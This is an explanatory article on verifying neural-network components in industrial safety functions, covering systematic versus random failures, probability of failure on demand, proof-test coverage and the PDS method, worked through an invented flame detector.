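# Verifying learned components in safety functions whose failures are systematic

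## Random and systematic failures in a safety function

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly to keep people safe, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high or a circuit that stops a press when a hand reaches under it. Engineers call such an action a safety function, and an occasion that calls for it a demand. A safety function brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. The main international standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes for electrical and electronic safety systems in general. Particular industries derive their own standards from it.

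Many functional safety methods were developed for parts that corrode, fatigue or burn out. A neural network can fail without doing any of these. Whether engineers can show that a safety function containing one is dependable enough depends a good deal on the old distinction between random and systematic failures.

### The flame detector and its safety integrity level

The figures in this section are for an invented flame detector. A camera monitors the area around a fuel line in an industrial plant. A neural network on a small processor analyses the images, and when it detects a flame, the device closes the fuel valve. A fire breaks out there about once in ten years, and the device stays in service for 15 years. Technicians test it every year. The network does not change after delivery, and it misses 2 in 1,000 real flames.

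If the device closes the valve when there is no fire, the plant loses production, but engineers class the failure as safe. A failure that would leave the valve open during a fire is dangerous. Built-in diagnostics detect some dangerous failures, such as a dead camera, within moments. Those that stay hidden until a test or a fire reveals them are called dangerous undetected failures. In the example, the hardware has a dangerous undetected failure rate of 1×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 114 years of operation.

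The usual measure of such a function is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that the function does not act when a demand comes. An average is needed because a device that passed its test yesterday almost certainly works, but is slightly less likely to work eleven months later. With a yearly test, the flame detector's hardware has a PFD of about 0.0044.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, gives the bands as follows.

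| SIL | PFD, for functions in low demand | The same as a frequency of failure | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in high or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 demands | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

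Low demand means at most one demand a year, and the flame detector is well below that limit. A light curtain that stops a press whenever an operator reaches in may face hundreds of demands in a shift, and some functions, such as holding a machine below a safe speed, operate continuously. Both kinds of function are measured by their average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH), because a demand follows a failure almost immediately.

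The committee behind the standard never published its reasons for the limits of the scale, but Lundteigen offers plausible ones. A function that fails more than once in ten demands hardly counts as protection. A failure probability below 1 in 100,000 generally cannot be achieved, and where demands are rare, nobody could collect the statistics to support such a claim. The flame detector, for example, will encounter only one or two fires in its whole service life.

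The safety function's hardware has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0044, which falls in the SIL 2 band. The network's miss rate of 0.002 would also fall in that band if read as a PFD. But the two figures have very different origins, and a yearly test affects them differently, so simply adding them could mislead an engineer.

### Faults, failures and their causes

The international vocabulary that Lundteigen follows defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform as required, and a fault as an inability to perform as required due to an internal state. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* describes a failure as an event at a point in time and a fault as a state that lasts. Their example is a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. The closing function fails when the closing time exceeds 15 seconds, and the valve stays faulty until someone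 repairs it.

Suppose corrosion roughened the stem a little each winter until the valve took 16 seconds. That is a random hardware failure, in which a physical part degrades and the function fails at a time nobody can predict. A plant with several hundred such valves will still see failures at a fairly steady rate. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the definitions of IEC 61508 and warns that "random" here means "that your kit breaks", not what it means in statistics.

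All other failures are systematic. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in specification, design, training, software or operation, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector in the wrong location, which may never detect smoke although every part of it works. Replacing it with a new unit in the same place would not help. According to the notes to the standard's definition, which Ladkin reproduces, maintenance without modification will usually leave the cause in place. The notes add that one can deliberately provoke a systematic failure by simulating its cause. Testers can use this method if they know what to simulate.

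The corroded valve's failure leaves a fault behind, whereas the smoke detector has its fault from the day of installation and fails only when there is smoke. Lundteigen and Rausand adapt a diagram of this from ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability modelling, in which a failure requires both an existing fault and a condition that can trigger it. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, uses the report's wording, by which a systematic failure occurs with a probability of 1 once the conditions hold. A system can therefore be free of systematic faults under one set of conditions and have many under another.

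Random and systematic failures are harder to separate on a working plant than their definitions suggest. Maintenance crews seldom have time to trace every cause, so they fix many systematic faults in ways that let the faults recur, and the repeat failures are counted in the same statistics as random failures such as corrosion. Lundteigen expects systematic faults to be the largest contributor to the failure rates that plants experience, partly because manufacturers leave them out of their own figures. The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

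To address random failures under IEC 61508, the designer starts by collecting a failure rate for each part, combining the rates according to the system's layout, and comparing the result with the band for the required SIL. The standard's justification, in the passage Ladkin quotes, is that engineers can predict failure rates from hardware degradation with reasonable accuracy. According to the standard, they cannot do this for systematic failures because the events leading up to them are too hard to foresee.

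So the standard relies instead on rules about how people specify, write, check and change a system, with stricter rules at higher SILs. IEC (2010), in its summary of the part on software, mentions requirements for any organisation that modifies safety software and for development tools, including language translators and debuggers. The reasoning is that disciplined work introduces fewer mistakes and catches more of them before delivery. This is sensible, but it does not measure the particular product, and specialists disagree about whether a systematic fault can have a probability at all.

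The 2010 edition remains in force. Voting on a third edition, which clarifies how artificial intelligence fits within the standard's scope, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

### Why a frozen network fails systematically

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than being specified by a programmer. In the flame detector, it is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable constants called weights. Developers start with arbitrary weights and feed in images that people have labelled "flame" or "no flame". After each batch, an algorithm measures how far the outputs are from the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the outputs mostly agree with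 the labels. The developers then freeze the weights, after which the network computes one fixed function from images to verdicts.

Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* that IEC 61508 generally assumes software faults are systematic, which would make every fault of a learned system systematic too, although the standard is not explicit about this. They count biased datasets and fragile models among such faults and compare them to ordinary software bugs.

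It is hard to dispute that a frozen network's failures are systematic. The network always gives the same output for the same image, so if it misses a flame in an image once, it will miss it every time. Every installed copy has the same weights and therefore the same fault. If a thousand plants each install one of these detectors for 15 years, they can expect about 1,500 fires in total and about three misses by the network, and any image that causes one unit to miss a fire would cause the other 999 to miss it too. Mounting two identical detectors side by side, the most obvious precaution, therefore offers little protection against these failures. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a replicated systematic fault causes several channels to fail at once under similar triggering conditions, where a channel is one complete path that can carry out the safety function by itself.

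The network does not wear out, and its weights are the same after 15 years as when it left the factory. The camera, the processor and the valve do age, and a hardware problem in one of them can lead to a systematic failure in the network. For example, a lens that clouds over sends the network images unlike those it had in training.

### The failure region and the operational profile

The detector's systematic failures can look random from outside, because it catches hundreds of flames and then misses one for no visible reason. The randomness is in which flame the detector encounters.

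Consider every image, or every short run of video, that the camera could ever deliver. The failure region is the set of those inputs on which the component gives a dangerous output: here, the real flames to which the network answers "no flame". As long as the weights stay put, so does the region. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the two in a single formula for classifiers:

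probability of misclassification = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

The integral runs over all possible inputs x. Op(x) is the probability density of x as the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. The integral therefore gives the probability that the component will misclassify the next input. Dong and colleagues regard this probability as a natural extension of the PFD.

Two adjustments turn it into the PFD of a learned component in a safety function. I(x) should count only dangerous errors, since a false alarm is a failure in the safe direction. The profile should also cover only demands. At 25 frames a second, the camera delivers nearly eight billion frames in ten years, almost all without a fire, so an error rate per frame would be almost useless for estimating the chance of missing a fire. The PFD is then the probability that a demand falls in the failure region.

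Suppose the network's 2 in 1,000 misses all come from flames that start with a low sun behind them. If 1 percent of flames at the plant start this way and the network misses one in five of them, its miss rate is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. At a west-facing site where 10 percent of flames start against a low sun, the same detector would have a miss rate of 0.02, which would move it from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1 even though the network's weights were unchanged. A miss rate therefore depends on both the network and the site, and a supplier's figure is incomplete without the profile behind it.

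The shape of the failure region also matters. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop presents experimental and theoretical evidence that failing inputs in software form contiguous patches, which he calls "blob" defects. If each input resembles the one before, the chance of failure is therefore not constant. A program can run for a long time outside a patch, but once inside it is likely to fail repeatedly. Successive frames of one flame are very similar, so 200 of them are probably much nearer to one trial than to 200. Networks may also have a second kind of failure region. Dong and colleagues stress that a small disturbance to an image can change a network's answer, which suggests small pockets of failure scattered among inputs that the network otherwise handles well.

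### How a learned component differs from written software

Hand-written software also fails systematically, and engineers have decades of practice in dealing with this, much of which starts from a specification. The whole requirement for a pressure trip might be to close the valve above 12 bar. Nobody can write a comparable rule for "flame" in terms of pixel values, which is the main reason to train a network. Labelled images take the place of the missing specification, but they cover only the cases that somebody happened to collect.

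A reviewer can also read the pressure trip's code line by line. A network's weights can be inspected too, but they are only numbers, and no separate section of them deals with low sun. Petersen and colleagues list medical cases of faults that can go unnoticed in the weights. In one, surgical markings on the skin influenced a system meant to recognise melanoma. In another, a system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital process data, almost regardless of the X-ray. A reviewer would have questioned a line of code that checked for surgical markings.

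Programmed and learned components also differ in how they are repaired. A programmer who finds the wrong threshold in the pressure trip corrects one line and can usually trace what the correction affects. A network that misses flames against a low sun is trained further on more such images, which normally shifts weights throughout the network. The retrained network detects some low-sun flames that the old version missed, but it may miss flames that the old version caught. Dong and colleagues therefore describe a loop of debugging, retraining and assessing, in which the network is reassessed after each retraining.

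The network has no full specification to check it against and no readable logic, so verifying it depends heavily on testing. A yearly test of the valve and the camera is useful because either may have failed since the last one. The network, however, is the same as when it passed last year. What can a test show about it, whether technicians run the test once or every year?

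## How periodic proof testing works and what its coverage measures

The flame detector's yearly test is a proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal dangerous undetected failures so that technicians can repair them. Without such tests, nobody would know whether a device still worked. The fuel valve, for example, stands open for months at a time and would look the same if it seized. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes the definition from IEC 61511, the process industry's counterpart to IEC 61508. By that definition, any repair should return the system to an "as new" condition, or as close to it as is practical.

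### The average over a test interval

Suppose technicians have just tested the detector and found it working. The usual model gives its hardware a constant failure rate λ, so a working device is equally likely to fail in any hour, whatever its age. The probability that it has failed by time t after the test is 1 − e^(−λt). Green and Bell replace this expression with λt, which is a good approximation while λt is below about 0.1. The detector's λ is 1×10⁻⁶ per hour and a year has 8,760 hours, so the probability rises almost linearly from zero to 0.00876 just before the next test a year later.

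A fire can break out on any day of the year, so the PFD is the average height of that line. With τ as the test interval:

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = (1/τ) · λτ²/2 = λτ/2

For the detector, this gives 0.00438, or the 0.0044 used so far. The same result can be reached without calculus, since a failure is as likely to occur early in the interval as late and so stays hidden for half the interval on average. The hardware therefore spends an average of about 38 hours a year failed without anyone knowing. This average comes from a few units that spend months in that state, while most spend no time in it.

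The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) plots the probability of failure on demand over several test intervals as a sawtooth curve. The probability rises until each test, then drops to zero because the technicians have either confirmed that the device works or repaired it. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that the average can meet a target that the peaks exceed. If the plant tested the flame detector every two years, the average would be 0.0088, still within the SIL 2 band, but the probability just before each test would be 0.0175. With a test every three years, the average itself would rise to 0.013, which is in the SIL 1 band.

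The formula leaves out the time a failed device spends under repair, which matters little here because a 24-hour repair would add only 0.000024 to the PFD. Hauge and colleagues count this downtime separately because the staff know about it and can take precautions or stop production.

The failure rate is a larger source of error. Green and Bell give the example of a company that recorded 14 dangerous failures among 750 identical devices over ten years. Dividing 14 by the 65.7 million hours of operation gives a rate of 2.1×10⁻⁷ per hour. Such a count includes only failures that somebody found. Conditions also differ between sites, and The 61508 Association says rates for similar components commonly vary by up to a factor of three in either direction. A flame detector that failed three times as often as expected would have a PFD of 0.013.

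### Where real tests fall short

The expression λτ/2 is correct only for a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, such a test takes place under the same conditions as a real demand, reveals every dangerous undetected failure, and introduces no new ones. Repair must also leave the equipment as good as new. They regard these assumptions as unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to reality.

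Fire detectors are usually tested under conditions that differ from a real fire. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Testing and Maintenance* that no one would want to test the fire detectors on an offshore platform by starting a fire. At the plant with the flame detector, technicians might shut off the fuel, hold a test lamp in front of the camera and watch the valve close. This would reveal a dead processor or a seized valve, but not a worn valve seat that lets fuel through under pressure, because there is no pressure during the test.

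The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, has seen the same problem on chemical sites. Its guidance for inspectors, *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, covers safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves that together carry out safety functions. HSE says periodic tests sometimes do not reveal all hidden failures, for several reasons. Testing some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, would destroy them. Others cannot be tested in the usual way while the process is running, or testing them would expose technicians to high pressure or toxic material. Some failure modes cannot be tested directly at all. In other cases the test method is inadequate, for instance because it does not check each of several redundant channels.

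Green and Bell also identify omissions that a better procedure could correct, such as not checking for blockages in the narrow pipes that carry pressure to an instrument, or not checking that a valve closes fully. But even a good procedure has to fit around production. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems*, an article on British industry guidance, notes that plants may rarely be able to take a system out of service to test it from end to end.

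Technicians can also introduce a failure during one test that the next test finds. Hauge and colleagues mention detectors left in override and sensors left isolated from the process by a closed valve. After such a mistake, the function is unavailable from the first day of the new interval, when the sawtooth curve shows a zero probability of failure.

HSE is concerned that PFD calculations are typically based on the assumption that the tests reveal everything. If a plant's tests are weaker than its designers assumed, it has less protection than its documents state, even though its test records may show no problems. Bell and Main (2012) report in *Proof Testing … the Challenges* that people operating such systems often do not fully understand what an effective proof test involves.

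### Coverage and the failures that accumulate

Proof-test coverage, written C here, is the fraction of dangerous undetected failures that a proof test reveals. With a coverage of 90 percent, the failures that the test can reveal occur at a rate of 0.9λ, and technicians clear them out every year. The rest occur at a rate of 0.1λ and stay hidden until a fire exposes them or the plant replaces the device. They have the whole service life T in which to accumulate, so the average PFD has two terms:

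PFD ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

If the plant overhauls the device thoroughly enough to make it as good as new, T is the time between overhauls.

The flame detector stays in service for 15 years, or 131,400 hours. At 90 percent coverage, the failures that the test can reveal contribute 0.9 × 0.00438 = 0.0039 to the PFD. The failures it cannot reveal are only a tenth of the total, but they contribute 0.1 × 0.0657 = 0.0066, more than 60 percent of the PFD. The total PFD is about 0.0105, just over the SIL 2 limit of 0.01, so the hardware that qualified for SIL 2 with perfect tests qualifies only for SIL 1.

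With imperfect tests, the graph of failure probability is still a sawtooth, but the probability just after each test is higher than it was after the previous one. Just after the test at the end of the tenth year, the probability that the device has failed is 0.0088. With perfect tests, it would be that high only just before a test.

Testing every month could restore the SIL 2 figure by reducing the first term to 0.0003 and the total to 0.0069. In the Control Global article *SIS*, the safety engineer William Mostia objects that this doesn't solve the underlying problem, because technicians would only be checking the same failure modes more often. He asks whether an operator would be happy to run a plant around the clock with 10 percent of its safety functions unverifiable. The objection is fair, although more frequent testing does help with the other 90 percent. No testing frequency can bring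 the detector's PFD below 0.0066. Replacing the detector after ten years would also restore SIL 2, with a PFD of 0.0083, and would shorten the time that untested failures can stay hidden, but the plant would be discarding the device before the end of its useful life.

A proof test is meant to reveal a failure before a demand occurs. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, a worked example for inspectors, gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. With one fire in ten years and a yearly test, the product for the flame detector is 0.1, which is acceptable. For failures that the yearly test cannot reveal, the interval is the full 15 years and the product is 1.5. There is a 78 percent chance of at least one fire in that time, so a fire may well be the first real test for those failures. Hauge and colleagues remark that finding a failure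 at that point is too late.

### Partial tests

Some tests have low coverage by design. To test a shutdown valve fully, operators must close it, which often means stopping the plant, and shutdowns and restarts carry their own risks. In a partial stroke test, the valve moves only part of the way, perhaps 15 or 20 percent, and then returns. This shows whether the valve has stuck without disturbing production. Lundteigen and Rausand call such a test partial because its scope is limited on purpose. They call a test imperfect when its conditions differ from those of a real demand, and a partial test can also be imperfect.

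To show how much a partial test can achieve, HSE uses the example of a valve that operators can test fully only at a plant shutdown every four years. It stresses that the figures are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Failures per year | Does a partial stroke reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid (the electrical pilot valve) fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
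| Other unknown failures | 0.006 | No |

Without partial tests, the valve's PFD is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. With a partial stroke every three months, the failures in the first two rows contribute 0.001, while those in the last two still contribute 0.007 × 4/2 = 0.014. The total is 0.015, less than half the original figure. Even hourly partial strokes would not bring the PFD below 0.014.

According to Rausand and Lundteigen, some plants use this gain to lower the PFD by keeping full tests as frequent as before, while others space the full tests further apart to save money at the same PFD. Partial tests also add wear to parts such as the solenoid, and the test equipment may introduce new dangerous failures. A plant that spaces out its full tests also checks less often whether the valve closes and seals completely.

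### How engineers estimate coverage

Engineers estimate coverage from a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. They can't measure coverage directly because that would require a list of the failures the test missed. For each failure mode, they estimate its share of the dangerous undetected failures and the probability that the test will reveal it, then multiply the two. Adding the results gives the coverage. *How to calculate proof test coverage*, from exida, applies this method to every part in a product.

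Rausand and Lundteigen apply the method to a partial stroke test. They base the shares in their example on expert judgement combined with data from OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the oil and gas industry. The last column below is the product of their figures.

| How the valve fails | Share of failures | Chance that the test can reveal it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% | 32% |
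| Starts, but does not reach the end position | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Moves too slowly | 24% | 70% | 17% |
| Leaks slightly when closed | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaks badly when closed | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 65 percent. Rausand and Lundteigen then multiply this sum by a factor for how far the plant can trust the test's result. They derive the factor from ten weighted questions, such as whether the equipment measures the movement of the valve stem or only registers that the valve left its position and came back. In their example the factor is 0.89, which lowers the coverage to about 58 percent.

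This procedure makes the reasoning visible, so a colleague can challenge a particular figure, but much of that reasoning is still opinion. If another expert gave the test a 40 percent chance of revealing a slow valve, instead of 70 percent, the coverage would be 51 percent. On the checklist, a "no" still counts half as much as a "yes", so a plant with "no" for every answer would have a factor of 0.5. Mostia calls the usual coverage figure an educated guess, because engineers have no recognised way to calculate it easily.

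The guesses tend to be too high for several reasons. The simplest is that many people assume a proof test is 100 percent effective, as Stewart (2017) notes in an article on valve testing. When a manufacturer supplies a figure, it covers only the device. Mostia points out that it leaves out local plant and process conditions, such as a fluid that clogs pipes or erodes a valve seat. Technicians may also make mistakes because the procedure is too long or confusing. And an analyst can only list failure modes that somebody has thought of. In HSE's valve example, the largest entry is "other unknown failures", which HSE cautiously treats as undetected. Leaving that entry out would raise the calculated coverage of the partial stroke test from 56 to 90 percent.

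These errors matter because coverage strongly affects the PFD. The flame detector needs about 91 percent coverage to stay within the SIL 2 band, and its designers are unlikely to know the true value to within one percentage point. Lundteigen and Rausand advise checking a manufacturer's figure against the actual test conditions. Mostia suggests asking the manufacturer which dangerous failure modes the recommended test does not fully cover, then improving the test until coverage exceeds 95 percent. Mostia's suggestion seems more useful, because a better test protects the plant even if the estimate of its coverage remains rough.

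### Test-independent failures and the PDS method

Coverage fits failures that develop over time, such as a valve seat that slowly erodes. It fits less well when the fault was there on the day of installation. The Norwegian oil industry uses a method that handles such faults differently. It is called PDS, a Norwegian acronym for "reliability of computer-based safety systems", and the research institute SINTEF developed it with oil companies, equipment vendors and consultants. The 2009 handbook by Hauge and colleagues defines the method's main measure, critical safety unavailability (CSU), as follows:

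CSU = PFD + P_TIF

P_TIF is the probability that the function fails on demand because of a test-independent failure, which is a hidden failure that the periodic test cannot reveal and that appears only during a real demand.

The handbook's examples of such failures are ordinary. Technicians often test a gas detector by feeding gas into its housing through a special port. The detector passes if the sensor responds, even if the main ports, where gas from a real leak would enter, are blocked. A shutdown valve may close in every regular test but fail in an emergency because its actuator is too weak to close it against full process pressure. A programmer's error in the shutdown logic may remain because the testers never try every combination of cause and effect. Repeating these tests more often would not help, since the actuator, for example, was already too weak when the valve passed earlier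 tests.

P_TIF therefore does not depend on the test interval. On a graph, it raises the whole sawtooth curve by the same amount, so the probability of failure no longer returns to zero after a test. Lundteigen (2016), in *On industrial practices and use of the PDS method*, gives the usual value as 5×10⁻⁴ for a single component and describes it as a pragmatic measure without much theoretical foundation. If the flame detector's camera, processor and valve each received this value, P_TIF would be 0.0015, and the total with perfect yearly tests would rise from 0.0044 to 0.0059. With monthly tests, the PFD would fall to 0.0004, but P_TIF would still be 0.0015, about four-fifths of the total.

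Analysts can allow for an imperfect test through either coverage or a constant. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, offer no general rule for choosing between them, but suggest asking whether regular testing has any effect on the failure in question. Testing does not correct a badly placed fire detector, so they consider the constant more suitable there, and the same reasoning applies to the flames that a frozen neural network misses. By contrast, Hauge and colleagues mention a failure caused by wear, in which a worn valve stem causes an internal leak that regular stroke tests do not reveal. The chance of such a leak grows with age, which the coverage formula reflects but a constant does not. An analyst who uses both must take care not to count the same failure twice.

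### Whether to put a number on systematic failures

The gas detector's blocked port may be a random failure, but the weak actuator and the programming error are systematic. Analysts who follow IEC 61508 leave systematic failures out of the PFD, whereas those who use PDS try to count them. They include systematic failures that a proof test can reveal, such as a detector left in override, in the failure rate λ along with corrosion and wear, and put those that no test can reveal in P_TIF.

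Hauge and colleagues accept that the standard's approach is understandable, since rates of systematic failure depend on the application. For example, a weak actuator is harmless on a low-pressure line, and no manufacturer can know where every valve will be installed. Mostia goes further and says that adding systematic failures to random ones is like adding apples and oranges. He would rather engineers reduce systematic failures until they no longer matter much.

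The argument for counting systematic failures in the PFD is that a plant installs a safety function to reduce a risk by a certain amount, and a valve that stays open endangers the people near the fuel line whether the cause is a design error or rust. Lundteigen asks why anyone who wants to meet a PFD requirement would deliberately exclude some of the contributions. Hauge and colleagues report that manufacturers often claim failure rates ten or more times lower than plants have experienced, and they see the missing systematic failures as one important reason. A manufacturer may reasonably say that such failures are not its responsibility, but the plant is still exposed to them. Hauge and colleagues also want a plant's figures to show the benefit of any measures it takes against systematic failures.

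The two approaches are more similar in practice than they look. Plant statistics mix the two kinds of failure, so an engineer who takes a failure rate from an industrial database is already counting some systematic failures, whether or not the standard requires it. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021) state in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* that SINTEF also bases its own data handbook on field feedback. Hauge and colleagues observe that IEC 61508 itself provides a way to quantify common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several channels at once, and that many of these failures are systematic.

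The argument for counting systematic failures is strongest for those that proof tests reveal. Plants repeatedly find detectors in override and can work out a rate from their records. P_TIF has much weaker support because, by definition, the tests supply no data on it. The handbook includes methods for adapting the value to a particular application, but an analyst who uses the standard 5×10⁻⁴ gives a carefully specified valve the same value as a badly specified one. Adding the constant is still more realistic than adding zero, and it stops designers from claiming an ever lower PFD by testing more often. Hauge and colleagues present the results of such calculations as a basis for comparing designs, not as true values. The plant could do little to check the constant for the flame detector, because real fires are too rare.

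## What repeated testing finds in a learned component

In a fire, the flame detector can fail because its hardware has broken or because its network does not recognise the flame. Both probabilities are small, so the chance of either is close to their sum. If p is the network's miss rate and the yearly hardware tests are perfect, then:

PFD ≈ λτ/2 + p = 0.0044 + 0.0020 = 0.0064

Testing more often reduces only the first term.

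| Test interval | Hardware | Network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.0088 | 0.0020 | 0.0108 |
| 1 year | 0.0044 | 0.0020 | 0.0064 |
| 6 months | 0.0022 | 0.0020 | 0.0042 |
| 1 month | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 0.0024 |

No test interval brings the total below 0.002. If a test reveals a seized valve, technicians can repair it, but the frozen network produces the same outputs every year, and a replacement unit would have the same weights. The miss rate therefore behaves like the constant that the PDS method adds for test-independent failures. Testing with new flames provides more evidence about p, but the developers could have gathered that evidence before delivery.

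The calculation can easily omit p, as it does for one commercial flame detector. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) describes a detector that uses a neural network to process infrared signals. It gives the version with a plain analogue output a PFD of 1.7×10⁻⁵, assuming a proof test every 90 days and four hours for a repair. The manual's hardware failure rates account for the whole figure. Undetected failures contribute 0.7×10⁻⁵ and the repair time for detected ones contributes 1.0×10⁻⁵, so the PFD does not include flames that a working detector fails to recognise.

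This omission is usual under IEC 61508, and the detector is also certified to the software part of the standard. But if the network missed even 1 flame in 10,000, the total would be about 12×10⁻⁵, seven times the published figure.

### Coverage weighted by demand

Tests can still expose some trained-in faults, but coverage needs a different definition for them. Hardware analysts weight each failure mode by how often it occurs. A trained-in fault is present all the time and causes harm only when a demand meets it, so its weight should be the share of failing demands it causes:

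C = Σ pᵢdᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a demand arrives under condition i and the network misses it, and dᵢ is the probability that the test exposes that fault.

Suppose the detector's misses come from ten conditions, such as steam, fog or a flame half hidden by a pipe. The test programme exposes the faults in nine of them. It does not expose the fault in the tenth, a low sun behind the flame, which accounts for 0.0018 of the total miss rate of 0.002. Coverage is therefore 90 percent by number of conditions but 10 percent by contribution to the miss rate. Correcting the nine known faults without creating new ones would reduce the miss rate to 0.0018, whereas finding and correcting only the low-sun fault would reduce it to 0.0002.

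A test that includes a condition may still not expose the fault. Suppose 0.9 percent of flames start against a low sun and the network misses one in five of those. A technician who stages a single low-sun flame has an 80 percent chance of seeing the detector pass, so d is 0.2 and coverage by demand rises only to 28 percent. A technician who stages 14 such flames has about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

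The weights are hard to obtain because they should reflect how often each condition is present during fires. Weather records show how often the sun is low overall, but fires may be more common during start-up or maintenance than at other times. As with hardware, the analysis also leaves out any condition that nobody has thought of.

### What can change between tests

The network's weights should stay the same, but the equipment and the plant around it change. Periodic tests of a learned component are most useful for finding these changes.

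| What may have changed | Suitable test | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights, or the processor's arithmetic | Stored images with known answers | Whether the network handles other images |
| Lens, camera position, wiring or valve | A light source at the fuel line, with the valve connected | Whether the network recognises real flames |
| Surroundings or fuel | New flames, with a person confirming each one | Performance in conditions nobody staged |
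| Software version or settings | Comparison with the approved version | Whether the approved version is good enough |

### Stored images and faulty processors

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) report a computing fault that ordinary monitoring did not reveal. They placed a small computer board in a proton beam to test its suitability for space. The board ran an image classifier repeatedly on ten pictures in random order, and the team compared each answer with the known label. In one block of 100 classifications, the first 61 answers were correct and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird.

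During those 39 errors, an answer still arrived every 23 or 24 milliseconds and the program reported no fault. The power readings were normal, and a memory test had passed just before the block began. Only the comparison with the labels revealed the problem. A scheduled reload then ended the observation, so the team could not tell how long the fault would have lasted.

Memon and colleagues checked 6,200 answers and found one other event of this kind, in which three answers were wrong. Two events under an intense beam are not enough to estimate how often a processor in a plant would fail this way, but they show that checking whether a processor is running cannot replace checking its answers.

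A similar fault in the flame detector could be harder to notice, because a network stuck on "no flame" gives the same answer as a working one that has had no fire in view for years. The stored images must therefore include flames. Checking one image takes a fraction of a second, so the check can run more often than the yearly test. If the detector checked a stored flame image every minute, a stuck answer would become a detected failure. The designer would have to block the signal to the valve during each check and make sure it was restored afterwards. Comparing the network's numerical scores as well as its chosen class would make the check more sensitive. The proton experiment recorded only the highest-scoring class, so it could not reveal smaller errors that left that class unchanged.

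A chip can also test its own arithmetic. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes such a test for a grid of multipliers that runs neural networks. Each time the chip loads a group of weights, it feeds four short test inputs through the grid and compares the sums with values calculated beforehand. In simulations of permanent faults throughout the circuit of an 8-by-8 grid, the test detected 94.1 to 94.3 percent of the faults across three well-known networks.

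The test missed the others because the weights in use did not exercise them. Such a fault may be harmless to the current network but could cause errors after retraining changes the weights. The 94 percent figure also applies only to the grid. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that earlier simulations of faults in neural networks could not reproduce errors in a chip's control logic, such as a flipped bit in the counter that tracks the next instruction.

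A falling number of discoveries is not good evidence of high coverage either. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) discusses tests of up to several hours for defective chips that passed the manufacturer's checks. The tests often seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer defective chips, but further testing then found many more.

### Testing from the camera to the valve

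Stored images enter the system after the camera, so they cannot reveal a dirty lens. The commercial detector checks its own optical path every two minutes, but General Monitors still tells users to clean the window and check the sensitivity regularly. MSA Safety's *FL4000H Multi-spectrum IR Flame Detector*, a product page for the same device, describes a test mode for checking all the outputs with a special lamp.

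If technicians hold the lamp directly in front of the camera, the test can pass even when a knock has turned the camera towards a wall. Placing the lamp at the fuel line would also check the aim. A very bright lamp can hide the effect of a dirty lens, so its brightness should be close to that of the faintest flame the detector must catch.

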